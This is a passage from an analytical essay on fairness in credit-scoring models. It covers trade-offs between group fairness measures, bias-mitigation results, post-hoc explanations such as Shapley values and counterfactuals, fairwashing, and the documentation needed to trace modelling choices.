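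Better data can't settle this conflict unless they show that the base rates are equal. The measures treat different things as relevant. Under demographic parity, a group's lower repayment rate is no reason to approve fewer of its members. Under equalized odds, repayment is a legitimate reason to treat people differently, but no group should have higher error rates than another. Predictive parity is closest to the lender's point of view, since it requires approvals to be equally safe in each group.

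The conflict is weaker for a lender that wants only to narrow the gaps, not close them. Across the models that Kozodoi and colleagues tested, the gap in approval rates and the gap in error rates had a rank correlation of 0.95, so models with a small gap in one usually had a small gap in the other. Such a lender can often narrow both, although it still has to decide how much narrowing is enough.

### Equal approval in the two-group example

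The model approved 780 people in A and 660 in B. To equalize the approval rates, the lender could approve 120 more of B's 340 refused applicants. Of those 340, 60 would repay and 280 would default, so 120 chosen at random would include about 21 who repay and 99 who default. The lender could instead refuse 120 of the people it had approved in A, which would leave nobody in B better off. If those 120 were chosen at random, about 111 of them would have repaid.

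| | Original model | Approve 120 more in B | Refuse 120 in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A (repay / default) | 720 / 60 | 720 / 60 | 609 / 51 |
| Approved in B (repay / default) | 540 / 120 | 561 / 219 | 540 / 120 |
| Share of repayers approved (A / B) | 90% / 90% | 90% / 94% | 76% / 90% |
| Share of defaulters approved (A / B) | 30% / 30% | 30% / 55% | 25% / 30% |

Both new columns satisfy demographic parity but not equalized odds. Someone who looked only at the approval rates could not distinguish a policy that granted 120 extra loans from one that needlessly refused 120 people.

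The refusals in A illustrate the levelling-down objection, which Weerts and colleagues cite from Derek Parfit. One can always make people equal by making the better-off worse off, even if this does not help the worse-off. Someone who values equality for its own sake might still see some good in the refusals, but applicants in B are unlikely to welcome them when they gain nothing.

Real methods select better than chance because they normally change the decisions closest to the cut-off, but this improvement is limited. Only 60 of B's refused applicants would repay, so even a lender with perfect foresight would have to add at least 60 defaulters to reach 120. In A, only 60 of the approved applicants would default, so the lender would have to refuse at least 60 people who would have repaid.

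Whether the extra loans help group B depends on how much a default harms the borrower. Suppose, as before, that a loan is worth $1,000 to someone who repays it. With random selection, the borrowers in B gain overall only if a default costs each defaulter less than about $214. With perfect selection, the threshold rises to $1,000. A default that ruins someone's credit record for years could easily cost more than that, and the intervention would then harm the group it was supposed to help.

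These figures assume that the records correctly show who would repay. Suppose instead that half of B's 400 "defaulters" would have repaid if the lender had given them the extra time it gave people in A. B's true base rate is then 80%, the same as A's. If the model refuses the misjudged people as often as the real defaulters, 200 of the 340 refused applicants would repay if given the extra time. Of 120 chosen at random from those refused, about 71 would repay and 49 would default. The lender still can't tell which of the 120 it had misjudged, but the same intervention on the same data now does much more good, so the belief about what caused the gap matters a great deal.

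None of the three measures covers what happens to applicants after the decision. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) notes that research on fair lending has focused on the decision itself and neglected refused applicants' chances of future approval. If refused applicants in one group could qualify by paying off a credit card, while those in the other would need ten more years of credit history, equal approval rates today would not remove that large difference.

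### When the measure becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to this. Equal error rates may be good evidence that a model treats two groups alike, as long as nobody has manipulated them. But an algorithm designed to equalize error rates can do so in any way that works, including ways unrelated to the reason for wanting them equal.

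Predictive parity gives an easy example. In the original model, 92.3% of the approved applicants in A repay, compared with 81.8% in B. The lender could remove this gap by refusing 82 people in A who would repay and approving 82 others who would default. It would still approve 780 people in A, and about 81.8% of the approved applicants in each group would repay. A lender is unlikely to do this on purpose, but software may do something similar when optimizing for a larger goal. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes cases where a decision-maker that maximizes its own utility under a fairness constraint does best by approving the "worst" members of the smaller group, because rejecting the best applicants there lets it keep the best in the larger group.

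Weerts and colleagues' main example is a well-known method that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro published in 2016. It takes a finished model and gives each group its own cut-off. This is often not enough for equalized odds, which requires two approval rates to match across groups. In that case, the method picks two cut-offs for a group and decides at random which one applies to each applicant.

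Suppose a model predicts well for group A, and with the usual cut-off the lender approves 90% of the group's applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. With the best cut-off for group B, it approves 80% and 30%. Moving a cut-off doesn't make the scores more accurate, so the lender can't bring B up to A's figures, but it can bring A down to B's. Suppose it would approve 70% of A's repayers and 5% of its defaulters with a strict cut-off, and 98% and 75% with a lenient one. If the lender randomly assigns nine in every 14 applicants in A to the strict cut-off and the other five to the lenient one, it approves 80% of A's repayers and 30% of its defaulters.

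Equalized odds now holds exactly, and nothing has changed for anyone in B. If A has 800 repayers and 200 defaulters, the lender wrongly refuses 80 more people than before and wrongly approves 20 more.

Using chance raises further problems. Two people in A with identical records can get different answers, and neither can learn why, because the difference is due only to chance. The method draws lots only for applicants who score between the two cut-offs. This seems reasonable if they are the borderline cases, but Weerts and colleagues point out that nothing limits how far apart the cut-offs can be. In the example, 364 of A's 1,000 applicants fall between them.

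Weerts and colleagues allow that some interventions can help. If an employer can interview only 20 people, turning down someone in one group makes room for someone in the other, so levelling down does help somebody. A lender with a fixed sum to lend might be in the same position. Separate cut-offs also work well when the lender knows what it is correcting. For example, if biased managers have marked everyone in one group down by about the same amount, an employer can lower the cut-off for that group by that amount, though somebody first has to establish how large it is.

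The alternative to making the model worse for A is to make it better for B, usually by collecting more data about B. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects to research that showed extra information about a disadvantaged group could improve both accuracy and fairness, but treated collecting it as morally neutral. Cooper argues that collecting it puts the burden of surveillance on people whom governments and companies already watch more closely, and thinks this would almost certainly be unfair in mortgage lending. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an applicant with a thin credit file might be glad to have years of rent payments count. But the surveillance is a real burden, and none of the fairness measures include it.

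### What interventions do to credit models

Reweighing, one of the oldest interventions, changes how much each past case counts in training. Each combination of group and outcome is weighted by the share of cases it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In the two-group example, 70% of applicants would repay and half of all applicants are in B, so repayers in B would make up 35% of the data if group and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 35/30, or about 1.17. The other weights are 0.875 for repayers in A, 1.5 for defaulters in A and 0.75 for defaulters in B.

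After weighting, both groups appear to repay 70% of the time, and a default in A counts twice as much as one in B. In effect, the builders train the model as if the groups were equally good borrowers. That may be right if the records are unfair to B, but the builders are still making a substantial claim about the world when they choose this software option.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) reports how reweighing and two other methods performed on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. It compares a disadvantaged group, identified by postcode area and surname, with other applicants.

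| Model | AUC | Disadvantaged group's approval rate ÷ other applicants' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression with reweighing | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Boosted trees with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighing raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points, so the model ranked about 11 more pairs in every 1,000 in the wrong order. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each applicant's group from what the first has learned, and the first is penalised whenever the second predicts correctly. The third method changed only a neural network's decisions near the cut-off and raised its ratio to 0.81. The study concludes that fairness reduces accuracy less than people tend to assume.

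Some of the study's figures don't fit together. It reports that the original approval rates differed by 5.7 percentage points and had a ratio of 0.67, which implies rates of about 12% and 17%. But about 85% of applicants repaid, so a model that approved so few people would be wrong about at least two-thirds of all applicants, and the study reports an accuracy of 78.5%. Either one of these numbers is wrong or they come from different cut-offs. The study also states that no model used the group as an input, yet it lists the group among the variables in the logistic regression. The direction of the results is plausible, but a lender shouldn't rely on the exact figures.

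A small loss of AUC can also mean a large loss of profit. In 2021, Kozodoi and colleagues tested eight interventions on seven credit data sets, with applicants under 25 as the protected group. Reweighing narrowed the gap in approval rates by 66% and lowered AUC by only about 3%, but it lowered profit by 23%. Another method, which approves borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group and refuses borderline applicants from the other, narrowed the gap by 75% and lowered profit by 31%. The cheapest method cost about 4% of profit and narrowed the gap by less than 12%.

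The method of Hardt and colleagues did worst. It lowered profit by about 60%, and the gap in error rates that it is designed to close grew by 11% on average. One likely reason is that a lender has to fit the method to one set of people and use it on another. The smallest data set had 1,000 applicants, of whom about 190 were under 25, and cut-offs that equalize the error rates for so few people may not equalize them for other applicants. The average may also exaggerate the failure, because a tiny gap can grow by a large percentage without mattering much.

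Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated how much profit a lender would lose at different levels of fairness. Reducing the average difference in error rates to below 0.2 cost about 5% of profit, and eliminating it cost more than 35%. They consider getting below 0.2 a reasonable reduction at a fairly low cost. But a difference of 0.2 still allows one group's error rates to be 20 percentage points worse, and a lender can't determine from the data whether that is good enough.

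Results seem to vary a good deal between lenders. In the Southern European study, the neural network was more accurate than logistic regression but less fair. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) summarizes research on a large UK credit dataset in which machine learning improved accuracy without consistently reducing fairness. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) compared 12 interventions on real consumer loans and found that some were less accurate than their inventors had reported. A lender therefore has to test an intervention on its own applicants to know how much accuracy it would lose.

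### The same score for different people

Two interventions can produce equally fair and accurate models but change the decisions for different people. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two corrected versions of the same biased model, which have equal accuracy and fairness scores. One closes the gap between men and women by refusing a man whom the old model approved, so that a third of the applicants are approved. The other closes it by approving a woman whom the old model refused, so that two-thirds are approved.

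They then tested several interventions on five data sets, one of them about credit, and tuned them to reach similar accuracy and fairness. For each data set, they divided the number of people whose decisions every method changed by the number whose decisions at least one method changed. This overlap was always below 9%, and below 2% for the methods that aimed at demographic parity on the credit data.

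The low overlap is less surprising than it sounds because, on the credit data, one method changed 0.42% of decisions and another changed 18.41%. Even if the second had affected everyone the first did, the overlap could not have been much above 2%. The low figure is therefore not evidence that the methods prioritise different people, but it does show that two models with similar scores can result from changing few decisions or many, which an applicant would probably want to know.

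Differences between runs of the same method are a better sign of arbitrariness. Krco and colleagues ran each method ten times. One method changed 18.41% of credit decisions on average, but only 0.03% of decisions changed in every one of the ten runs. For nearly everyone it affected, whether their decision changed depended partly on the run. The method that changed 0.42% of decisions involves no randomness and changed the same ones each time.

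More recent work suggests that groups don't share this kind of arbitrariness equally. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) studies the full set of models whose accuracy is close to the best possible, using German credit records and two other data sets. It estimates the chance that a person's prediction flips from one of these models to another as

q = 1 / (1 + e^(C × |2p − 1|))

where p is the best possible estimate of the person's probability of a good outcome, and C depends on the data and on how much accuracy one is willing to give up. Someone exactly on the line, with p = 0.5, has an even chance of a flip. If C were 10, the chance would be about 12% for someone with p = 0.6 and 0.03% for someone with p = 0.9. The average chance differed between protected groups and others, so some groups were more exposed to inconsistent decisions. An intervention that works by changing borderline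 cases acts on the very people whose results were least stable to begin with.

The choice of method can also commit an institution to a target it would not defend openly. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tests six ways to correct the output of early-warning systems for students that don't require access to the vendor's model. One sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the system flags half of every group, whatever the group's base rate. The paper notes that this necessarily makes the system worse at finding the right people in the groups whose base rates are furthest from a half. A bank that picked this method from a list might adopt a policy of approving exactly half of every group without meaning to.

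### Is any group measure a requirement of fairness?

Some philosophers think the search for the right group measure is largely a mistake. Brian Hedden and Robert Long have argued that a perfectly fair procedure can still have unequal error rates, so fairness can't require equal ones. In an example of the kind they use, each of 200 people draws a weighted coin labelled with its true chance of heads, either 80% or 30%. The people go at random into two rooms of 100. By luck, 80 people in room 1 and 20 in room 2 have the 80% coins. A program reads the labels and predicts heads for the 80% coins and tails for the rest.

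In room 1, the program correctly predicted heads for about 64 of the 70 people who got heads (91%). In room 2, it did so for 16 of 40 (40%). Among those who got tails, it wrongly predicted heads for 53% in room 1 and 7% in room 2. The predictions badly violate both equalized odds and demographic parity, but nobody has grounds for complaint, because the program used the best possible information, applied it to everyone in the same way and did not use room membership.

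The coin program does satisfy calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group: P(repay | score, A) = P(repay | score, B) for every score. Predictive parity is cruder because it groups together everyone above the cut-off. Hedden allows that calibration may be a requirement of fairness, and its appeal in lending is easy to see. If a score of 700 means a 90% chance of repayment for men and 80% for women, a lender that treats the two scores alike will misjudge the chance of repayment for at least one group.

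*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) shows how a score that is accurate overall can hide such a difference. In its example, a model gives each of 100 released prisoners an 80% chance of reoffending, and 80 of them do. But 81 of the prisoners are men, and 80 of those men reoffend. None of the 19 women do, so the score greatly overstates their risk.

The usual argument for calibration is that a given score should mean the same risk for everyone, so that a lender with a single cut-off holds all applicants to the same standard. The main objection, which Loi and Heitz also discuss, is that calibration concerns what the lender should believe, not what it should do. Two people can agree about an applicant's risk but disagree about how bad it would be to refuse that applicant wrongly. If wrongful refusals fall mainly on one group, its members may have a complaint even when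 every score is accurate. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates, so the lender has to choose between them.

Loi and Heitz think the answer depends on the case. They count a practice as unfair if it makes people worse off because they belong to a socially important group, such as a sex or an ethnic group. In a recommendation system, scores that mean different things for different groups can make one group's choices worse, so calibration is required. In another case, a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores with equal error rates, and this isn't unfair because no group is worse off as a result. They accept that equal error rates can't be required in every situation, as the coin example shows, but equal error rates can still matter in some.

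Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give another reply in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*. They point out that the groups in Hedden's and Long's examples have no causal influence on anything. Being in a particular room doesn't make anyone's coin worse, whereas race in a racist society can affect what people earn and therefore whether they can repay. They propose to compare only groups that plausibly help to cause the inequality. This is a good answer to the coin example, but it doesn't justify any particular measure. Unequal results between such groups may call for a justification, but it remains open whether equal error rates would provide one.

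In their framework, the choice of groups is one of six value-laden questions. The others are what counts as a benefit to the lender, what counts as a benefit to the applicant, which facts about people give them a claim to equal treatment, whether the goal is equality or something else, and how much profit to give up for it. One alternative to equality is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which would rule out levelling down. Most fairness software has built-in answers to all six questions.

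Calibration is also too easy to satisfy to guarantee fairness. In the two-group example, a lender could give everyone in B a score of 60%, the group's average, and score the people in A individually. As long as people in A with a score of 60% also repay 60% of the time, the scores are perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 75%, the lender then refuses everyone in B, including the 600 who would have repaid. Defenders of calibration would rightly reply that the lender should have used the information it had about each person, but that is a further requirement, and somebody has to decide how much information is enough.

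A lender that checks whether its scores are calibrated and otherwise leaves the model alone still assumes that it has measured men and women equally well. It can check calibration only against recorded repayments. If its clerks gave men more time to pay, men and women with a score of 80% will appear to repay equally often, because the clerks' leniency affects both the scores and the records.

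## What an explanation of a model shows about the choices behind it

Applicants who are turned down for credit usually want to know why. Software can now produce an answer for almost any credit model, however complicated. Such an answer is called a post-hoc explanation, meaning an explanation of a model's output that is worked out after training. The fourth premise of the argument examined here is that such explanations don't give people the account that lenders owe them.

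People who want a credit model explained may be asking how it works in general, why the lender refused a particular person, or why the builders made it judge people in this way. A lender can answer one of these questions without answering the others. For example, "Your missed payments lowered your score" gives a reason for one refusal, but the applicant still doesn't know how much missed payments count for other people, or why the lender thinks they should count at all.

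### Dividing up a score

Feature attribution takes the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score and divides it among the facts the model uses. The best-known version uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together among its members.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 500 + 2 × income (in $1,000s) − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years of credit history

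and takes off another 30 points if someone earns less than $45,000 and has missed more than two payments. It approves anyone who scores at least 560. The average applicant earns $50,000, has missed one payment and has ten years of credit history, which gives a score of 610. Dina earns $40,000, has missed three payments and has twelve years of history. She scores 490, so the lender refuses her.

We can divide the 120-point difference by starting with the average applicant and swapping in Dina's facts one at a time. Changing the income first lowers the score by 20. Changing the missed payments next lowers it by 110, 80 for the two additional missed payments and 30 for the extra penalty, which now applies. If the missed payments change before the income, the extra penalty is attributed to income instead. The three facts can be swapped in six different orders, and each fact's Shapley value is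 its average effect across them.

| | Income | Missed payments | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income changes before missed payments (3 orders) | −20 | −110 | +10 |
| Missed payments change before income (3 orders) | −50 | −80 | +10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −35 | −95 | +10 |

The general formula for fact j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, S is any set of facts that leaves out j, and v(S) is the score when the facts in S are Dina's and the rest are the average applicant's. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j.

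The three values add up to −120, and missed payments are the main reason. But the result depends on whom Dina is compared with, and somebody has to choose that. If the lender compared her with the average approved applicant, and that person had 15 years of credit history, Dina's 12 years would take 15 points off her score instead of adding 10.

### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

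A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Software finds such a change by searching for an altered application that gets the desired result and is otherwise as close as possible to the original. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed the method in 2017, express this as finding the altered application x′ that minimises

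λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new score f(x′) is from the desired score y′, the second measures how much the application has changed, and λ sets the balance between them.

Dina needs 70 more points. One fewer missed payment would give her 40 for the payment itself and 30 because the extra penalty would no longer apply. Another $20,000 of income or another 14 years of credit history would also give her 70. Which change is smallest depends on how d compares dollars with payments. If one missed payment counts as much as $10,000 of income, the software will report the missed payment. If it counts as much as $25,000, the software will report the income. The smallest change may also be one that Dina can't make, such as having paid a past bill on time.

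Attribution and counterfactuals both help to explain why the lender refused Dina, but neither explains why a missed payment takes 40 points off the score or why the cut-off is 560. The formula makes it easy to see how this model works in general. For a model with hundreds of variables, builders can use other methods, such as the plots Bücker and colleagues describe, which show how the average prediction changes as one variable changes.

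### Too complex to follow, or too strange to judge

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two complaints that people may be making when they call a model a black box. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't make sense of the patterns behind them.

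Selbst and Barocas mention a study that found employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer. A hiring rule based on this would be very easy to understand, but it is hard to know whether it would be sensible, let alone fair. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing a browser is a sign of someone who makes active choices, which may be true or may just be a story that fits the data.

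Explanation methods make a model easier to understand, and people then rely on intuition to decide whether what it has learned is acceptable. Sometimes this works well. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, which anyone who knows about asthma would find suspicious. Patients with asthma had done better, but only because they came to hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, experts wouldn't have known whether the association was an error or a real medical finding.

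Selbst and Barocas also imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and gives worse results for Black applicants. The lead engineer is asked why the social media data should matter, and can only answer that "the data says so". Yet her team may have had a good reason to include the data, such as tests showing that the gap between groups was narrower with them than without them. Nobody could discover this by explaining the finished model's outputs, because the reason depends on a comparison with a model that the lender didn't use.

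The best argument for the fourth premise is that a modelling decision is a choice between options, and a post-hoc explanation covers only the option the builders chose.

### The case against individual explanations

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, take counterfactual explanations as their main example, though they think other post-hoc explanations have the same limits. Their argument runs:

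1. An explanation of one decision identifies the facts that mattered, but takes for granted that it is acceptable to judge people by those facts.
2. Discrimination through proxies shows only in the pattern of many decisions.
3. A visible use of race may be there to make errors more equal between groups.
4. So nobody can work out from explanations of individual decisions whether a model treats people acceptably.

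Dina's case illustrates the first step. She may believe that payments she missed while in hospital shouldn't count against her. The attribution shows her that missed payments took 95 points off her score, but not why the lender counts them, so she can't dispute the lender's reasoning.

Suppose that a model uses postcodes and that most people in one area belong to the same ethnic group. Every refused resident could receive a correct explanation that lists the postcode but not ethnicity, because ethnicity isn't in the model. To see how refusals differ between ethnic groups, someone has to combine many decisions with data on applicants' ethnicity. An applicant can't do that, but a lender or regulator often can.

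Attribution can also be used to study gaps between groups. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) applies Shapley-type values to the gap between groups instead of to one person's result, and uses them on census data to find which variables contribute to it. In Dina's model, leaving aside the extra penalty, suppose that members of group A earn $10,000 more than members of group B on average, have missed 0.4 fewer payments and have two more years of credit history. Their average score is then 46 points higher, with 20 points coming from income, 16 from missed payments and 10 from credit history. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* notes that standard explanation methods don't, by themselves, show which variables are associated with unfairness. The second step therefore holds for explanations of single decisions, but attribution applied to groups can show which variables contribute to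 a gap. An auditor could learn this way that income contributes 20 points, but not whether it should count so heavily.

The third step is that an explanation can mislead. If a lender uses group membership to equalize error rates, a counterfactual explanation may show that an applicant would have got the loan had they been of another race. That looks like plain discrimination, whatever the lender's purpose. (US lenders couldn't use race in this way, so the example applies better elsewhere.) A good purpose isn't enough to justify using race, since equalizing error rates can mean levelling down, which makes one group worse off without helping the other. The explanation would look the same whether or not the use of race helped anybody.

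The conclusion is a little too strong. If an explanation showed that a lender deducted points because the applicant was a woman, and the lender could give no reason for doing so, most people would judge the decision unfair. A single explanation can be good grounds for suspicion, but confirming or removing that suspicion usually requires the pattern of decisions and the lender's reasons. This is why Loi and colleagues propose "design publicity", in which institutions publish what a system is for and how well it achieves that purpose.

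### Fairwashing

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. A common way to explain a complicated model is to build a simple one that imitates it and show people the simple one instead. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest company could use this method to make an unfair model look fair.

Researchers trained a model on US census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the group they examined, the shares of men and women who received a favourable prediction differed by 13 percentage points. They then found a short list of rules that gave the same prediction as the model for 90.8% of these people, but with a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important input to the original model and the least important input to the rules.

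They could also tailor the rules to a single complaint. For each of 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction from the model, they found rules that gave her the same result and showed no gap among the people most similar to her.

Even if the two models agree 91% of the time, the remaining 9% is more than enough to hide a gap of 7 points. An auditor therefore needs to check whom the models disagree about, as well as how often. A lender could combine fairness hacking, which is choosing a test that makes the model look fairer, with fairwashing, which is presenting a substitute that looks fairer than the model itself.

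Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further, arguing that no method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model reasons fairly. Their proof uses a hypothetical system that behaves fairly on the cases an auditor tries and unfairly on real applicants. An auditor who obtained the lender's actual decisions could detect this, so the proof is less general than they suggest. But they also note that each person appears in real records as a member of only one group, so an auditor needs causal assumptions, as with counterfactual fairness.

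Checking that outcomes are equal can't replace examining how a model reaches them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) found in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* that models with fair outcomes could still rely on different factors for different groups. In experiments that included German credit records and US mortgage data, they compared each person's attributions with those of a close counterpart. If the counterparts also differed in other ways, those differences might explain some of the result.

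### Explanations that disagree

Even an honest lender may have several explanations to choose from. If its model consists of several hundred decision trees, the lender has no single list of weights to show an applicant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the lender might offer instead: the most important variable in a simpler approximation of the model, the change that would have reversed the decision, or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards.

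The type of model also affects the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between the attributions of models that gave the same predictions, using 24 data sets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models ranked the variables very differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type that learned from the same data agreed closely, but a tree-based model and a linear one often didn't. A linear model can't represent a combination such as the extra penalty in Dina's case, so it spreads the effect over separate variables. A lender that replaced one type with the other might refuse the same people but give them different reasons.

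The 35.4% figure may overstate the problem for applicants. Rank correlation counts the order of the least important variables as much as the order of the most important ones, so two models could have a low correlation but agree on the main reason for a refusal.

Testing which explanation is most faithful to the model may not identify the right one, because different tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has had a recent bankruptcy or has missed five payments. Both apply to Eli, but the lender tells him only about the bankruptcy. One test keeps only the bankruptcy, and the explanation passes because the lender would still refuse him. Another test removes only the bankruptcy, and the explanation fails because the lender would still refuse him for the missed payments.

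Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that tests of an explanation's faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test has to be justified by the explanation's purpose. For example, if Eli wants to know what to fix before he applies again, he needs to hear about the missed payments too. Like a fairness intervention, an explanation method requires new modelling decisions.

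### What explanations are good for

Suppose one of Dina's three missed payments belongs to someone with a similar name. The attribution points her to her missed payments, so she checks her record and finds the mistake. Once the lender corrects it, her score rises to 560 and she gets the loan. The attribution gives her practical help, although *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) describes attributions as an account of a model's weights that offers none.

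Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which means getting a better decision in future, from contesting a decision the lender has made. They separate both from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Counterfactuals suit recourse well. They are easy to produce, they don't require the lender to reveal its model's inner workings, and most people learn as children to think about what might have been. They are less useful for finding errors. If the software had told Dina only that she needed another $20,000 of income, she would have had no reason to check her missed payments.

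Contesting a decision is harder than it looks, even when an explanation reveals something absurd. Suppose it shows that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that the model is then probably wrong about somebody like her, but may still be right about her. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a refusal by its own standards:

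- the lender has incorrect facts about the applicant
- it has overlooked facts that would change the decision
- equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant

An explanation can help an applicant find incorrect facts, and she may already know which relevant facts are missing. But to learn what other models the lender could have used, she needs information about how the lender chose its model, which no explanation of the model's output contains.

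Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants try out a limited number of changes. Some websites already offer similar tools, such as a simulator that shows how opening a new card would affect a credit score. Selbst and Barocas see some value in this but warn that people who experiment with a complicated model may infer a simple rule that is false. They also object that advice on how to get a better result moves responsibility from the people who designed the system to the people it affects. Dina can follow such advice and get her loan without anyone asking whether the extra 30-point penalty was reasonable.

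### What a scorecard leaves out

A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough for people to read, because it could then show them the model itself instead of a simpler imitation that might mislead them. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call post-hoc explanation "fool's gold" and think it is better to be open about the trade-offs of simple models, which may be less accurate. Bücker and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their case study that explanation methods can make complex models about as interpretable as a scorecard. But they also report that logistic regression is still the standard in credit scoring, partly because its score is a sum of separate effects, so a lender can easily show how much each one contributed to a refusal.

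Some ethical choices are visible on a scorecard, which is an advantage over a model that nobody can read. The 1941 credit formula gave women extra points, and anyone who read it could see that and object. A reader can also compare the penalty for a late payment with the reward for a higher income and decide whether the balance seems right.

However, the card doesn't show what the builders rejected. Poretschkin and Naeven left age out of their models for ethical reasons, but another lender might leave it out because it didn't improve the predictions, and the two cards could look the same. The card that Bücker and colleagues built shows how many points an applicant gets for the time since their last delinquency, but not that the builders merged two of the bins by hand.

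The weights also don't show why the lender defined default as it did. A card built on the 90-day target may deduct points for seasonal work like Ana's. She could find the deduction on the card and check the arithmetic. But to learn why the lender treats someone who repaid everything as a bad customer, she would have to ask the people who chose the 90-day definition or find a record of their reasons.

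## Recording choices so that they can be traced

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who scores 610 because its cut-off is 620. The lender's files may contain everything needed to rebuild the model exactly, including the code, training data, random seed and cut-off. But they may contain no record of who chose 620, what other cut-offs they considered or why they preferred this one.

Traceability is the ability to follow an effect of a system, such as a refused loan, back to the decision behind it, the people who made that decision and their reasons. Kroll's similar definition in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) requires people to establish how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, and to connect these facts to the goals of those who govern it.

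### What logs, reruns and explanations leave out

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system and records about it. A log that software writes automatically is a record from the system, and might list each applicant's data, score and result. The minutes of the meeting where managers set the cut-off are a record about the system, and somebody has to decide to write them.

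Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the work and get the same result. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the tools that support it usually serve developers rather than the people who oversee them. An overseer also needs to know who approved a system and which risks they accepted.

Work can also be traceable without being reproducible. *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research* (Rogers, Akbaba and colleagues, 2026) discusses the design of data visualisations, where insights come from people's judgement over many rounds of work that nobody could rerun. It proposes keeping material from each stage so that others can see how a result developed. Much of model building is like this. Nobody could rerun the months in which CarCorp's staff settled on the line at 500, but dated notes could show when they chose it and what problem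 they were trying to solve.

An explanation of a model's output may not show who made the choices behind it or why. Dina learned that missed payments were the main reason for her refusal, but to trace the refusal to those choices, she would need to find out who added the extra penalty, what data they relied on and whether they considered people who miss payments because they are in hospital.

### From datasheets to reviewable decisions

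*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) describes two standard forms of documentation. One is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. Whoever collects a data set writes down why they collected it, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned it, and what uses it suits. Builders working with data from the German bank described earlier would learn from a datasheet that most of its applicants have no repayment outcome, which they could easily miss if they received only a file of accepted loans.

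Model cards followed in 2019. In these, developers describe a model's intended use, its training and test data, its performance for different groups, and any ethical concerns. A lender's card could give each group's approval rate at a cut-off score of 620. Both forms describe a finished product, so builders can complete them without mentioning the options they rejected.

An internal audit examines a product while it is still being developed. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) propose that a dedicated team of employees check before launch whether a product meets the company's declared ethical principles. Each stage of the audit produces documents that become part of the final report. Raji and colleagues borrow from aerospace, where engineers trace parts of a design back to the requirements behind them, and from the medical device industry, where US law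 requires manufacturers to keep a design history file that documents reviews, tests and changes throughout development.

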